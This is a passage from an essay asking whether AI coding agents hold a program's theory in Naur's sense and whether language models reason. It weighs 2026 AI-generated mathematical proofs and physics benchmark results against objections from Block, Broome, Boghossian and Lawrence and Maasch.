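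- They can respond well to a request for a change, because they see how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

Naur thought that documents can't carry this knowledge because it depends on recognizing similarities, and nobody can write down complete criteria for those. He compared recognizing these similarities to recognizing faces, tunes and the tastes of wines. More rules wouldn't help, since people can follow a rule well or badly. If following a rule well took another rule, that rule would need one too, and so on.

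He concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it continues to run and produce useful results. He first called reviving it, in the sense of rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone, "strictly impossible", but then softened this to say that revival is costly at best. It may also produce a theory that differs from the original and doesn't quite fit the code, so he thought a new team would usually do better to write the program again.

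Both of Naur's cases are anecdotes, though the compiler story is persuasive. The other is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories that only its long-standing programmers could reliably repair. In the compiler case, nobody compared group B with a second group that had the documents without the advice, or more time with the code. Naur dismissed the reported successes of programming methods because nobody had tested them with controlled experiments, but nobody had tested his own view that way either.

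### Whether an agent can have such a theory

Naur called programming a human activity and wrote that a program's theory is inseparable from human beings. If that is part of the definition, it excludes AI agents regardless of what they can do. He also argued that having a theory depends on recognizing similarities that can't be expressed as criteria. In 1985, this was a good reason to doubt that a machine could have a theory, since programmers usually had to give machines explicit criteria. But a language model learns similarities in training without anybody writing them down, and software now recognizes faces and tunes, two of Naur's own examples. His argument shows at most that nobody can put a theory into words, which doesn't rule out a machine acquiring one.

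In *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, a blogger who signs as Dave (2025) argues that AI models only appear to have theories. Dave quotes Ryle's comparison of a theory to a farmer's path. The farmer makes the path by digging and carrying gravel, and can then stroll along it. Explaining a theory is like strolling along the finished path. In Dave's view, people build theories by doing the work, whereas models train only on the texts people write afterward.

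This is a fair description of training on text, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model makes thousands of attempts at software tasks, and the agent's session, in which the agent searches the code, changes it and sees what happens. Dave's conclusion is also in tension with the definition he quotes, which says that a person with a theory can explain an activity and answer questions about it. If an agent consistently answers new questions about a codebase correctly, it isn't clear what makes the ability an illusion. "Illusion" is a reasonable word if the agent's answers go wrong as soon as the code is unusual, which anyone can test.

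*Programming as Theory Building (and What 2026 Might Demand)* (2025) similarly answers "Not really" to the question of whether agents can build theories. It explains that words like "think" and "know" are a projection that people use to understand how models work. This is a claim about the words, and it doesn't name a task at which an agent would fail for lack of a theory.

Goedecke agrees with Naur that a programmer's theory of a program matters more than its code, and thinks that agents can build such a theory. His first reason is that they make working changes, which on Naur's view requires a theory. He admits that this is inconclusive, since agents might be matching patterns from similar programs, or building small local theories that are good enough until too many changes depend on them. His other reason is that the process is visible in agents' logs, which are full of guesses about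 how the system works, followed by attempts to confirm or disprove them. When he debugs something, he usually has one or more agents working on the same problem, and sometimes they solve it first. He refuses to believe that anything can debug a million lines of code without a theory, and he doesn't care whether the theory is "real" or a synthetic equivalent.

An agent's commands are better evidence than its written guesses. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that intermediate tokens, which include those guesses, may not reflect how the model reached its answer. But if an agent guesses that a variable is empty, runs a command to print it and then edits the right line, the result of the check was in the prompt when the model wrote the edit. *Holding A Theory* takes a position between Dave's and Goedecke's, arguing that a model has no theory of the program and so tends to extend it in odd ways,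 but is inhumanly good at following the traces that somebody else's theory has left in the code.

Naur's compiler case suggests how to test this. People who know a program well could review an agent's proposed extensions, as group A reviewed group B's, and count how many ignore the existing structure. Goedecke does something similar every day. He starts two or three agents at once and quickly judges whether their work fits his mental model of the system. About 80% doesn't, often because the agent has failed to account for something. He examines the rest carefully and submits about half of it, or 10% of what the agents produce. But these are one engineer's estimates, and a person who runs several agents on a question expects to throw most of the results away. The figures would mean more with a comparison, such as how much he would keep from colleagues new to the codebase.

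### Starting again in every session

Goedecke thinks keeping a theory is the bigger problem. A model's training rarely includes a company's private code, so an agent has to work out the system again in each new session. In Naur's terms, each new session is an attempt to revive a program whose team broke up when the last session ended.

Agents therefore do many times a day what Naur called strictly impossible, and Cuadron and Gupta found that they complete nearly all single requests this way. One possible explanation is that Naur underestimated how much of a theory a reader can recover from code. He was thinking of people, who find the job slow and frustrating, whereas an agent can read dozens of files in a few minutes. Goedecke also thinks Naur overstated the point, at least for large programs.

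The other explanation is that agents succeed without recovering the theory. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behavior. Some extend the original design naturally, and others are patches unrelated to it. Both kinds pass a test that checks only behavior, and the damage from the patches appears years later, as it did with the compiler. A high pass rate on single requests is therefore compatible with either explanation.

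Companies can have agents keep notes between sessions. Naur would have expected this to help only a little, since notes are documents. Goedecke expects the next big improvement to come from elsewhere, perhaps from models that change their own parameters as they learn a codebase, or from prompts long enough to hold weeks of work. If either arrives, this objection to agents will mostly disappear. The claim that only people can have theories would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on memory.

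Relying on agents can also leave people with less of a theory of the program. Goedecke accepts that even a conscientious developer will understand the details less well than if they had written every line, but he replies that every mental model leaves something out. Programmers have long worked without knowing what their code does inside the operating system or the processor. In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum similarly observed that actuaries use mathematical tools whose foundations they don't understand. Goedecke's reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the operating system behaves the same way every time, while an agent may settle an open question differently from one day to the next.

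### Who settled the date order

In the date job, the order of day and month was a gap of the kind Weizenbaum describes. The function had to read 03/04/2026 one way or the other, so writing it closed the gap. But the function ran and the tests passed, and the employee never learned that there had been a choice to make. A human programmer who took the month-first order for granted would not have noticed the choice either. Code forces a choice without necessarily making anyone aware of it, and a computer is a merciless critic only of mistakes that stop the program or fail a test. She allows in a footnote that a program may run without doing what it should. That happened here, but it means that the precision of code did not expose the gap, as she expects it to.

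Her account also leaves unclear who chose the order. The employee gave the task its general purpose but didn't specify an order. The agent wrote the code that settled it, but in her view an agent can't choose, so part of the refinement has no programmer. This problem goes away if the agent stops to ask which order the customers use, as Claude Code can. The employee then has to think about the customers and decide, and so does the refining, leaving the agent with the routine work.

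Naur would ask who can explain how the function relates to the people filling in the forms. The agent can report that the function reads the month first, but it can't tell whether the customers write dates that way, because that information isn't in the files or the request. The contractor who received the same request can't tell either, so neither has the theory on this point, and Naur's view doesn't distinguish them on the day of delivery. It may distinguish them a year later if the company can still reach the contractor, who may remember the job and the customers, while a new session of the agent has only what somebody saved.

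Suppose the company starts accepting forms from a second country. Someone who has the theory knows that the date order depends on who filled in the form, so they record the country with each form and read its dates accordingly. Someone without the theory might guess from the numbers, treating the first number as the day whenever it is over 12. This guess handles 25/12/2026 correctly and passes any test that uses such dates, but it leaves 03/04/2026 ambiguous. Group B proposed this sort of patch. If two people expect different solutions from an agent here, their dispute is substantive, and they can settle it by giving the agent the job.

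### How teachers and programmers use the word

The Danish teachers of introductory programming mentioned solving problems and writing instructions about equally often in their definitions, so neither the broad nor the narrow sense has a clear majority among them. Communications of the ACM notes that one answer could count in several categories, so the teachers don't divide into two opposing groups. The importance of the computer came up in 28% of the answers and algorithms in 10%.

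The answers changed when the teachers were asked about a good programmer. For example, 11% named logical thinking and 9% creativity, neither of which had appeared in the definitions. The researchers suggest that the teachers may have defined programming on impulse, or simplified it for outsiders. The survey covered only people involved in teaching, so it is weak evidence of how professional programmers use the word.

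In *"Programming" and "Programmers" Mean Different Things to Different People* (August 2023), Laurence Tratt sorted the uses of these words he had encountered into three categories. His "narrow" programmers call themselves programmers, treat programming as a craft and will attempt arbitrarily complicated programs. A middle category contains system administrators, scientists and accountants, who program to get some other job done and would rather spend less time programming. His "broad" category adds people who speak of programming web pages in HTML, which describes a layout and has no sequence of changing states to think through. He regards the categories as parts of a continuous range, and one person can belong to different ones at different times.

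Tratt's "narrow" and "broad" differ from the senses of "programming" that divide the manager and the engineer, because they depend on who is programming and how complicated the programs are, not on whether the work includes deciding what the software should do. They don't match Naur's view either. Writing as a narrow programmer, Tratt says that how he programs often matters more to him than what he is programming. For Naur, programmers who don't know what their program is for lack its theory, however skilled they are.

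Tratt's categories matter most for claims about productivity. When he read in the *Economist* that an AI assistant made coders 30% more productive, he didn't believe it at first, because AI had no such effect on his own work on compilers. Then he remembered a small job in JavaScript, a language he barely knew, which he thought ChatGPT had let him finish in half the time. The figure was credible for the JavaScript job but not for the compiler work, though both were programming.

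## The view that AI reasons because it reaches correct conclusions on new problems

People who say that AI models reason usually define reasoning loosely. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a survey of how models behave on reasoning tasks, define it as "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information". Nathan Lambert uses a very similar definition, from the AI researcher Ross Taylor, in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025). For Taylor, reasoning is the process of drawing conclusions "by generating inferences from observations". These definitions are broad because many things satisfy them. (The broad sense of "programming" is different, since it asks for more than the narrow one.)

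### What the broad definitions require

Neither definition mentions consciousness, resemblance to human thought or freedom from error. Lambert thinks a useful definition should cover both what people do and what future machines will do. He compares human reasoning to the flapping wings of birds, which inspired people to build flying machines, though the machines that worked didn't flap.

In the date job, the agent was reasoning under either definition when it used an error message to work out how to fix the two-digit year. Nothing it had read showed whether the month or the day came first, so its month-first order was an assumption. The agent had enough information to conclude that the request was ambiguous. It either missed this or didn't act on it, which shows that a system can reason in the broad sense and still overlook something important.

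Models don't automatically count as reasoning under the broad definitions. Both define reasoning as a process, and Mondorf and Plank insist that accuracy alone shows little about how a model reaches its answers. In 2024 they judged that models tended to rely on surface patterns in their training data. Anyone who accepted their definition but rejected this judgment disagreed with them about how models reach their answers.

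The argument from results therefore works differently for reasoning than for programming. To the manager in the date job, producing code that passes the tests is programming. Correct answers to new problems, however, are evidence of reasoning, which nobody observes directly.

### The argument from new problems

Suppose a system regularly solves problems whose answers it can't look up or guess, and whose solutions take many steps that depend on earlier ones. The best explanation is that some part of the system makes inferences, meaning that it uses what it has established so far to work out what follows. This argument is weaker the better memory, luck or human help could explain the same success.

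Small error rates compound over dependent steps, as in the earlier calculation for chains of 20 requests. If one mistake ruins the answer, a 500-step solution in which each step is 99% reliable succeeds less than 1% of the time. To succeed half the time, the system needs about 99.86% reliability per step. Mondorf and Plank describe a 2023 study that used this compounding to argue that models were increasingly likely to fail as problems got longer. But models now solve very long problems, so either their steps are extremely reliable or they find and repair their mistakes. In both cases, what the model writes has to depend partly on whether a step follows from the earlier ones.

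In this argument, a problem is "new" if its answer wasn't available to the system. A problem that a physicist has already solved in unpublished notes still counts as new.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. Roughly, the conjecture is that in a problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximation can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step.

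The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*, including that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code is a redundant way of writing information that lets a test detect errors by reading only a few symbols. This one was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that researchers already knew. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and thought a proof using a more natural code might still exist. Apparently no human had understood the proof a day after the release. The bad writing makes the paper hard to learn from but doesn't affect whether the steps are valid.

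The conclusion was new, and by Moshkovitz's account so was the main tool. The model is also unlikely to have taken the proof from the leading human team. Dor Minzer of MIT and two students posted a 95-page proof of a related but weaker result on September 14, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The team hurried because Minzer had heard rumors three days earlier that OpenAI had proved the full conjecture.

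Other results were less original in their methods. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It is the claim that all the relevant zeros of this function have real part 1/2. A 199-page paper in the October release contains a proof that none has real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the paper includes one new technical tool, with proof, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. This is enough for the argument about reasoning, because the broad definitions describe reasoning as drawing new conclusions from known material.

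*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models proved a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis in November, using 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A proof that long is an extreme case of solving a problem with many dependent steps.

The success rate on open problems is much lower than these examples suggest. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results cover about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so a 6% success rate is not as poor as it would be on a school test.

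Luck is a poor explanation even for 6%. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. If a complete draft of a proof takes 50,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough for 400 drafts. Four hundred random drafts would have practically no chance of containing a valid proof of a hard theorem, so the model must have been choosing its steps well. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a lucky search can sometimes find, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Even a counterexample may take more than searching. Quanta Magazine describes the one that an OpenAI model found in May 2026, to an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points, as innovative because it used ideas from a distant field.

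Human help is also a poor explanation for most of the October results. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The result about the zeros is an exception, because OpenAI says it didn't use its standard procedure for it.

The best evidence comes from proofs that software has checked. About 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. In late November, Aaronson wrote that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed to be retracted, though several without one had. An AI soon also proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009 (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). Just before Thanksgiving,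 Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant within hours of each other, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Two companies' systems are unlikely to have both proved it by luck in the same week.

### Fifty calculations in physics

Physics provides better evidence of consistent success, though on less original problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations whose answers are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web search, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend a known result, so the answers are new but finding them doesn't take much originality.

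One problem is to calculate the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in a four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper covers a similar case in five dimensions. A physicist has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. This took an author of the earlier paper about a day. With web search, two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes, a mistake one would expect from a system that finds the closest match and copies it. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem.

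Memory played a part in the results. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still got 46 of the 50 problems right, and Opus 5.5 got 46 both with and without it. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from published papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. The models could have memorized these formulas but not the answers, which nobody had published.

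Some of the contributing physicists had used AI tools on their problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. But the grading gives good reason to doubt that leaks explain the score. The team at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right. A model that had memorized the experts' answers would have repeated their errors.

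The test graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), which describes another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. Two errors can cancel out, for instance. This is unlikely to have happened in most of 49 problems, but the physics results do leave the possibility open in any single case. A Lean proof doesn't, because the software checks every step of the finished argument. (It can't check how the model found the argument.)

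Chandra and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the score. Physicists reach a concrete calculation only after they have built a theory and found a good question to ask about it. In the team's experience, agents are poor at judging which questions are interesting, and agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. The test therefore covers only some kinds of reasoning, but someone who carries out a difficult calculation that another person has chosen is still drawing conclusions from available information.

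### The objection that models only predict the next token

Some critics say that language models don't reason, however good their results, because they only predict the next token. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), a philosophical defense of AI cognition, collects examples of this objection. The writer Cal Newport said that ChatGPT "just cranks out words one at a time", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids".

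Cappelen and Dever reply that it is a fallacy to infer "this is just an X" from "this is an X". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A van Gogh painting consists of pigments suspended in oil, but it is also an artistic treasure.

Cappelen and Dever think nobody knows how to prove a claim that a more careful critic might add, that next-token prediction fully explains everything a model does. They also ask whether "everything" includes abilities such as understanding a question. If it does, the critic has admitted that models have these abilities, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed, rather than shown, that models lack them.

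This last reply overlooks an argument that a critic can make. The critic can start from the model's answers, without calling them understanding, and try to show that a mechanism too simple to count as reasoning produces them all. Such arguments sometimes succeed, as when someone discovers that a pupil copied the answers from the back of the book.

Next-token prediction describes the form of a model's output and the first stage of its training, but not the mechanism by which the model arrives at its probabilities. Software that looked up every token in a table would be a next-token predictor, and so would software that worked out a proof and then wrote it down one token at a time. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call the critic's inference that a model doesn't reason because it predicts the next token the "redescription fallacy", because it treats a training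 objective as a complete description of what the trained system does. They add that later training optimizes models for other things. For coding agents, one of these is passing tests.

Other critics point to AI's mistakes. Cappelen and Dever describe a "Performance–Existence Fallacy", the belief that poor performance is evidence that an ability is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, but nobody concludes that they have no minds. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans are mindless because they can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

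Lambert makes a similar point about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple that tested models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Lambert objects that the models could not produce enough tokens to write out the largest solutions. Failing for this reason doesn't show whether a model can reason.

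Cappelen and Dever are right that it is a fallacy to infer from some failures that a system never reasons, but they go too far in suggesting that failures aren't even evidence. A pupil who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 but gets 8 × 7 wrong has probably memorized the answer. In the same way, the two models that used five-dimensional formulas for a four-dimensional problem probably retrieved them without working out whether they applied. Researchers look for such patterns by altering problems slightly.

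Cappelen and Dever's conclusion is much stronger than the claim that models reason in the broad sense. They start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and conclude that it is a complete cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. A person can accept their replies to the critics without accepting that conclusion.

### Block's lookup table

The classic objection to judging a system by its answers is a thought experiment from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block tries to refute a definition inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block uses "intelligent" to mean roughly "having thought or reason", so his argument applies directly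 to reasoning.

A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. To build Block's machine, a huge team of programmers records every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can give sensible replies in this way for the whole hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers.

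If Block is right, giving sensible answers to any set of questions is not enough to make a system intelligent, because intelligence also depends on how the system produces them. He doesn't require the process to be human, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent merely because they process information differently. To make his case, he needs only one kind of process that could produce sensible answers but clearly isn't intelligent.

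Block also denies that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning. In one of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but anyone who learns of the method will stop thinking he is a genius. People already accept that a performance can merely echo someone else's intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its internal process, shows that it isn't intelligent. But the chess example is hard to explain without looking at how Jones chooses his moves.

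Block's argument refutes a definition of reasoning based on outcomes. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so one imaginary machine can be a counterexample even if nobody could ever build it. The argument from new problems, however, concerns the best explanation of what real systems do rather than the definition of reasoning, and a machine that couldn't exist can't be that explanation.

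Even a very restricted version of the table would be impossibly large. Suppose the judge makes 30 remarks and chooses each from only 1,000 possible sentences. The table would need replies for 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table with one entry for each of the roughly 10¹³ tokens in Mellum2's training text couldn't cover even five remarks, which allow 10¹⁵ combinations. Millière and Buckner add that language models can memorize only a limited amount and that they produce text not in their training data, so the models are not literally machines of Block's kind.

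Block's idea of an echo also helps assess the 2026 results. If his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. As far as Moshkovitz could tell, nobody had thought of the code in the Unique Games proof before, and the experts who contributed the physics problems had given wrong answers to problems that Astra answered correctly. Block says that if people build a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows will be its own.

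Ruling out the table still leaves explanations other than reasoning. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated skeptic, who thinks that models interpolate, meaning that they succeed on problems similar enough to their training examples and fail on others. This is fairly plausible for the physics problems, most of which adapt published calculations, but less so for the Unique Games proof. If interpolation can produce a long series of steps that each follow from the earlier ones, it satisfies the broad definitions of reasoning. A skeptic who accepts that models do this but denies that they reason needs a more demanding definition.

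## The view that reasoning requires the right kind of process

More demanding definitions add a condition on how a thinker gets from premises to a conclusion. An example from the philosopher John Broome shows why such a condition seems necessary. You notice the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this reminds you that a building once stood there, which you had forgotten. A belief about the sun has caused a belief about a building, but you didn't reason from one to the other. Broome concludes in *Responses* (2016) that reasoning must be more than one belief causing another.

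### Following a rule and seeing a reason

Broome's own answer, in *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, is that a person who reasons follows a rule. He imagines that you believe platypuses aren't mammals if they lay eggs, then see one laying an egg and conclude that platypuses aren't mammals. You have reasoned if you reached this conclusion by applying a rule to what you believe. The rule is probably modus ponens, which takes you from p and "if p then q" to q. You don't have to be able to state it, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. It doesn't have to be a good rule either. Someone who goes from q and "if p then q" to p is reasoning, but incorrectly.

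Broome's account is hard to apply to machines. It describes only conscious reasoning, though he thinks unconscious reasoning may well exist. He also says that a reasoner operates on meanings rather than symbols. People who disagree about whether language models have beliefs or grasp meanings will disagree about whether the account could ever apply to one.

Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition" adds that you must take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because you do. In an example from *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012), you wake up and remember that it rained last night. You know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that they are wet and choose your shoes accordingly. The sunset example fails the condition because you never took the sun's position to be evidence of a building.

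One argument for the condition is that it would be very odd to conclude that you will pass a test because your horoscope promised great things, while also judging that horoscopes are no evidence of this. McHugh and Way (2016) reply in *Against the Taking Condition* that the oddness shows only that a reasoner mustn't think the premises fail to support the conclusion, not that the reasoner must think they do support it.

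A leading objection, which goes back to Lewis Carroll, is that the condition leads to a regress. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do. If this belief is another premise, you now have three premises instead of two, and you have to believe that the three together support the conclusion. That belief is a fourth premise, and so on, so you never reach the conclusion that the streets are wet. A defender can reply that the belief isn't a premise and has another role, such as helping you apply a rule. McHugh and Way think that nobody has explained this role without bringing in further inferences. They also suspect that the condition is too strict, because children seem to reason before they have any concept of a reason. Boghossian later acknowledged that quick inferences like the one about the rain don't seem to involve a state of taking.

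McHugh and Way distinguish taking the premises to support a conclusion from merely treating them as if they did, and find it plausible that inference involves the second. This weaker condition is much easier to apply to AI, because people can observe how a model treats its premises, while no output could settle whether it is in the mental state of taking them to support the conclusion. For example, if a model concludes from a prompt about rain that the streets are wet, people can remove the rain from the prompt and check whether the model still draws that conclusion.

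Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, apply a related test and reach a skeptical conclusion. Someone who has vomited after eating lutefisk will feel sick at the smell of it, even after learning that poison was the cause. The smell and the nausea are linked by association, which conditioning can change but reasons can't. They argue that if language models think at all, they think only by association, because further training changes their behavior as conditioning does. They also deny that chatting with a model amounts to giving it reasons, though they call this case especially tricky. It is the hardest case for their argument, because an agent that rewrites a date function after reading that the customers are Danish has responded to a relevant fact, whereas the nausea persists after the person learns about the poison.

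### A definition for machines

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, keep Broome's idea that reasoning is governed by rules but drop the requirement of consciousness. They presented the paper at a machine-learning conference in July 2026 under a new title, *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*. They object that researchers often claim to measure AI reasoning without defining it, so nobody can check whether the tests measure it. They don't try to settle whether current models reason, and they don't hold that reasoning requires understanding.

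In their definition, a system at step t is in a state Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩ with three parts:

- Bₜ is its beliefs, meaning the conclusions it has reached so far and any it started with.
- Eₜ is its evidence, the information it has received from outside.
- Rₜ is its rules, the operations it can apply to beliefs and evidence.

At each step the system receives any new evidence, then applies one rule r to update its beliefs and another rule m to update the rules themselves:

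Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

Rₜ₊₁ = m(Rₜ, Bₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁)

Apart from the beliefs it starts with, the system can get a belief only by applying a rule. "Rule" here includes theorems, formulas and policies that a system has learned from data. "Belief" means only a stored conclusion.

For example, suppose a program has to read the date 03/04/2026 on a form. It starts with two beliefs: if a form is Danish, its dates put the day first, and if its dates put the day first, 03/04/2026 means April 3. Its rules are modus ponens and a rule that leaves the rules unchanged.

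| Step | New evidence | Rule that updates beliefs | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The form is Danish | Modus ponens | The form's dates put the day first |
| 2 | None | Modus ponens | 03/04/2026 means April 3 |

The program stops when it has a belief about the date. Each step is valid, which for Lawrence and Maasch means that it came from applying one of the system's rules to its state. They require the system to apply the rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". The result can still be uncertain, since a system can apply Bayes' rule exactly when it updates a probability.

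A valid step is also sound if all the beliefs, evidence and rules behind it are true. Suppose an American living in Copenhagen filled in the form and wrote the month first. The program's steps are still valid, but they aren't sound, because its belief about Danish forms is false in this case.

Logicians use "valid" more strictly, calling an argument valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Under the new definition, "valid" means roughly that the system followed its own rules. A program with Broome's bad rule in its rule set could conclude that a form is Danish because its dates put the day first, and that step would be valid but unsound.

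### Reasoning zombies

Now suppose another program prints the same two conclusions without applying modus ponens, only because such sentences often follow one another in its training text. Lawrence and Maasch call such a system a reasoning zombie, after the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that acts as if it were conscious but has no experiences. A reasoning zombie produces text that reads like reasoning, but it lacks the mechanism that would make its steps valid.

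They regard a perfect zombie, which would behave like a true reasoner in every situation, as purely theoretical. Imperfect ones already exist, in their view, and researchers can often tell them from reasoners by testing. (Their conference slides, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), drop the zombies and speak of "emulation".)

A model's intermediate tokens don't show which kind of system it is. In the formal version of the definition, a reasoner can have a component that records each rule the reasoner applies and the resulting change of state, so the record is accurate by design. Intermediate tokens aren't guaranteed to be an accurate record. In an experiment covered in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), removing half of them barely affected performance.

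*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) takes the opposite view of emulation. It argues that some reasoning consists purely of imitating the principles of reasoning, and that people do this too when they use a learned shortcut without understanding why it works. One example is a pupil who divides by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying. Lawrence and Maasch would also count this as reasoning, because they require the pupil to apply the rule exactly but not to understand it. The two papers differ over a system that only approximates the rule. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* would still count some of what such a system does as reasoning, though it calls such reasoning brittle.

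### Choosing rules at random

Lawrence and Maasch separate applying a rule from choosing which rule to apply, and hold that only the application affects validity. They accept that a system could therefore choose its rules at random or with hostile intent and still reason validly. This is defensible, because a student who writes a page of correct steps that don't solve the problem has made no logical mistake.

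But the definition therefore leaves out most of what people admire in a good reasoner. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and at each step ten moves are legitimate but only one leads toward the theorem. A program that picks among these moves at random has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of finding the proof. If another program finds it on the first attempt, its steps are no more valid. The two programs differ only in how they choose moves, which is where Lawrence and Maasch say "agency, intelligence, or creativity may come into play".

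The definition matters for the mathematical results of autumn 2026 because it allows the part that chooses rules to be a black box that has learned from data. The combination of a language model that proposes steps and Lean, which carries out each step exactly or rejects it, therefore counts as a valid reasoning system. Mathematicians had used Lean for years without solving these problems, so when people say that a model reasoned its way to a new theorem, they are mostly praising its choice of steps.

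Lawrence and Maasch quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who noted that people can view the same theorem-proving program as searching or as reasoning. They call it search when they are interested in how it discovers a proof, and reasoning when they are interested in whether the conclusion follows. In a survey of AI researchers that the paper cites, 44.7% agreed that reasoning involves search. Lawrence and Maasch disagree, because a program with only one possible move at each step has nothing to search for.

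### Whether people would pass

People often apply rules inexactly. They lose track of a premise or make a mistake in a sum they know how to do. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about reasoning in people or animals, but in their glossary they define a reasoning task as one that would require an average person to reason, which assumes that average people can.

The answer depends on how strictly one reads the requirement of exactness. Suppose someone applies modus ponens correctly nine times out of ten. The formal definition of validity applies to single steps, so by that definition the person reasons most of the time. But if a rule must always be executed exactly, as the paper also says, the person isn't reasoning even in the nine correct cases. The first reading is much more plausible for people. Under it, a model that makes occasional mistakes could also reason most of the time.

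One way to defend people is to distinguish the rules a mind has from how well it follows them. Gottlieb and colleagues describe an account on which a rule can be built into a mind that usually breaks it, as long as the rule would describe every relevant step if nothing interfered. For example, a tired accountant who makes mistakes still has the rules of addition. But the same defense can be made for a model, and anyone who uses it needs a way to tell a rule that a system has but breaks from a rule that it never had.

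In *Responses*, Broome argues that nobody is really following a rule unless they could fail to follow it correctly. His example is someone who adds up a long column of numbers and checks the total by doing the sum again. Suppose that ten attempts give 4,812 seven times and three other totals once each. By the person's own rule, 4,812 is the right answer because it keeps coming up, and the other three attempts were mistakes. That answer may still be wrong by the ordinary rule of addition if the person adds in an eccentric way. Lawrence and Maasch adopted Broome's description of reasoning as a "rule-governed operation", but they require exactness, which is nearly the opposite of his requirement that error be possible.

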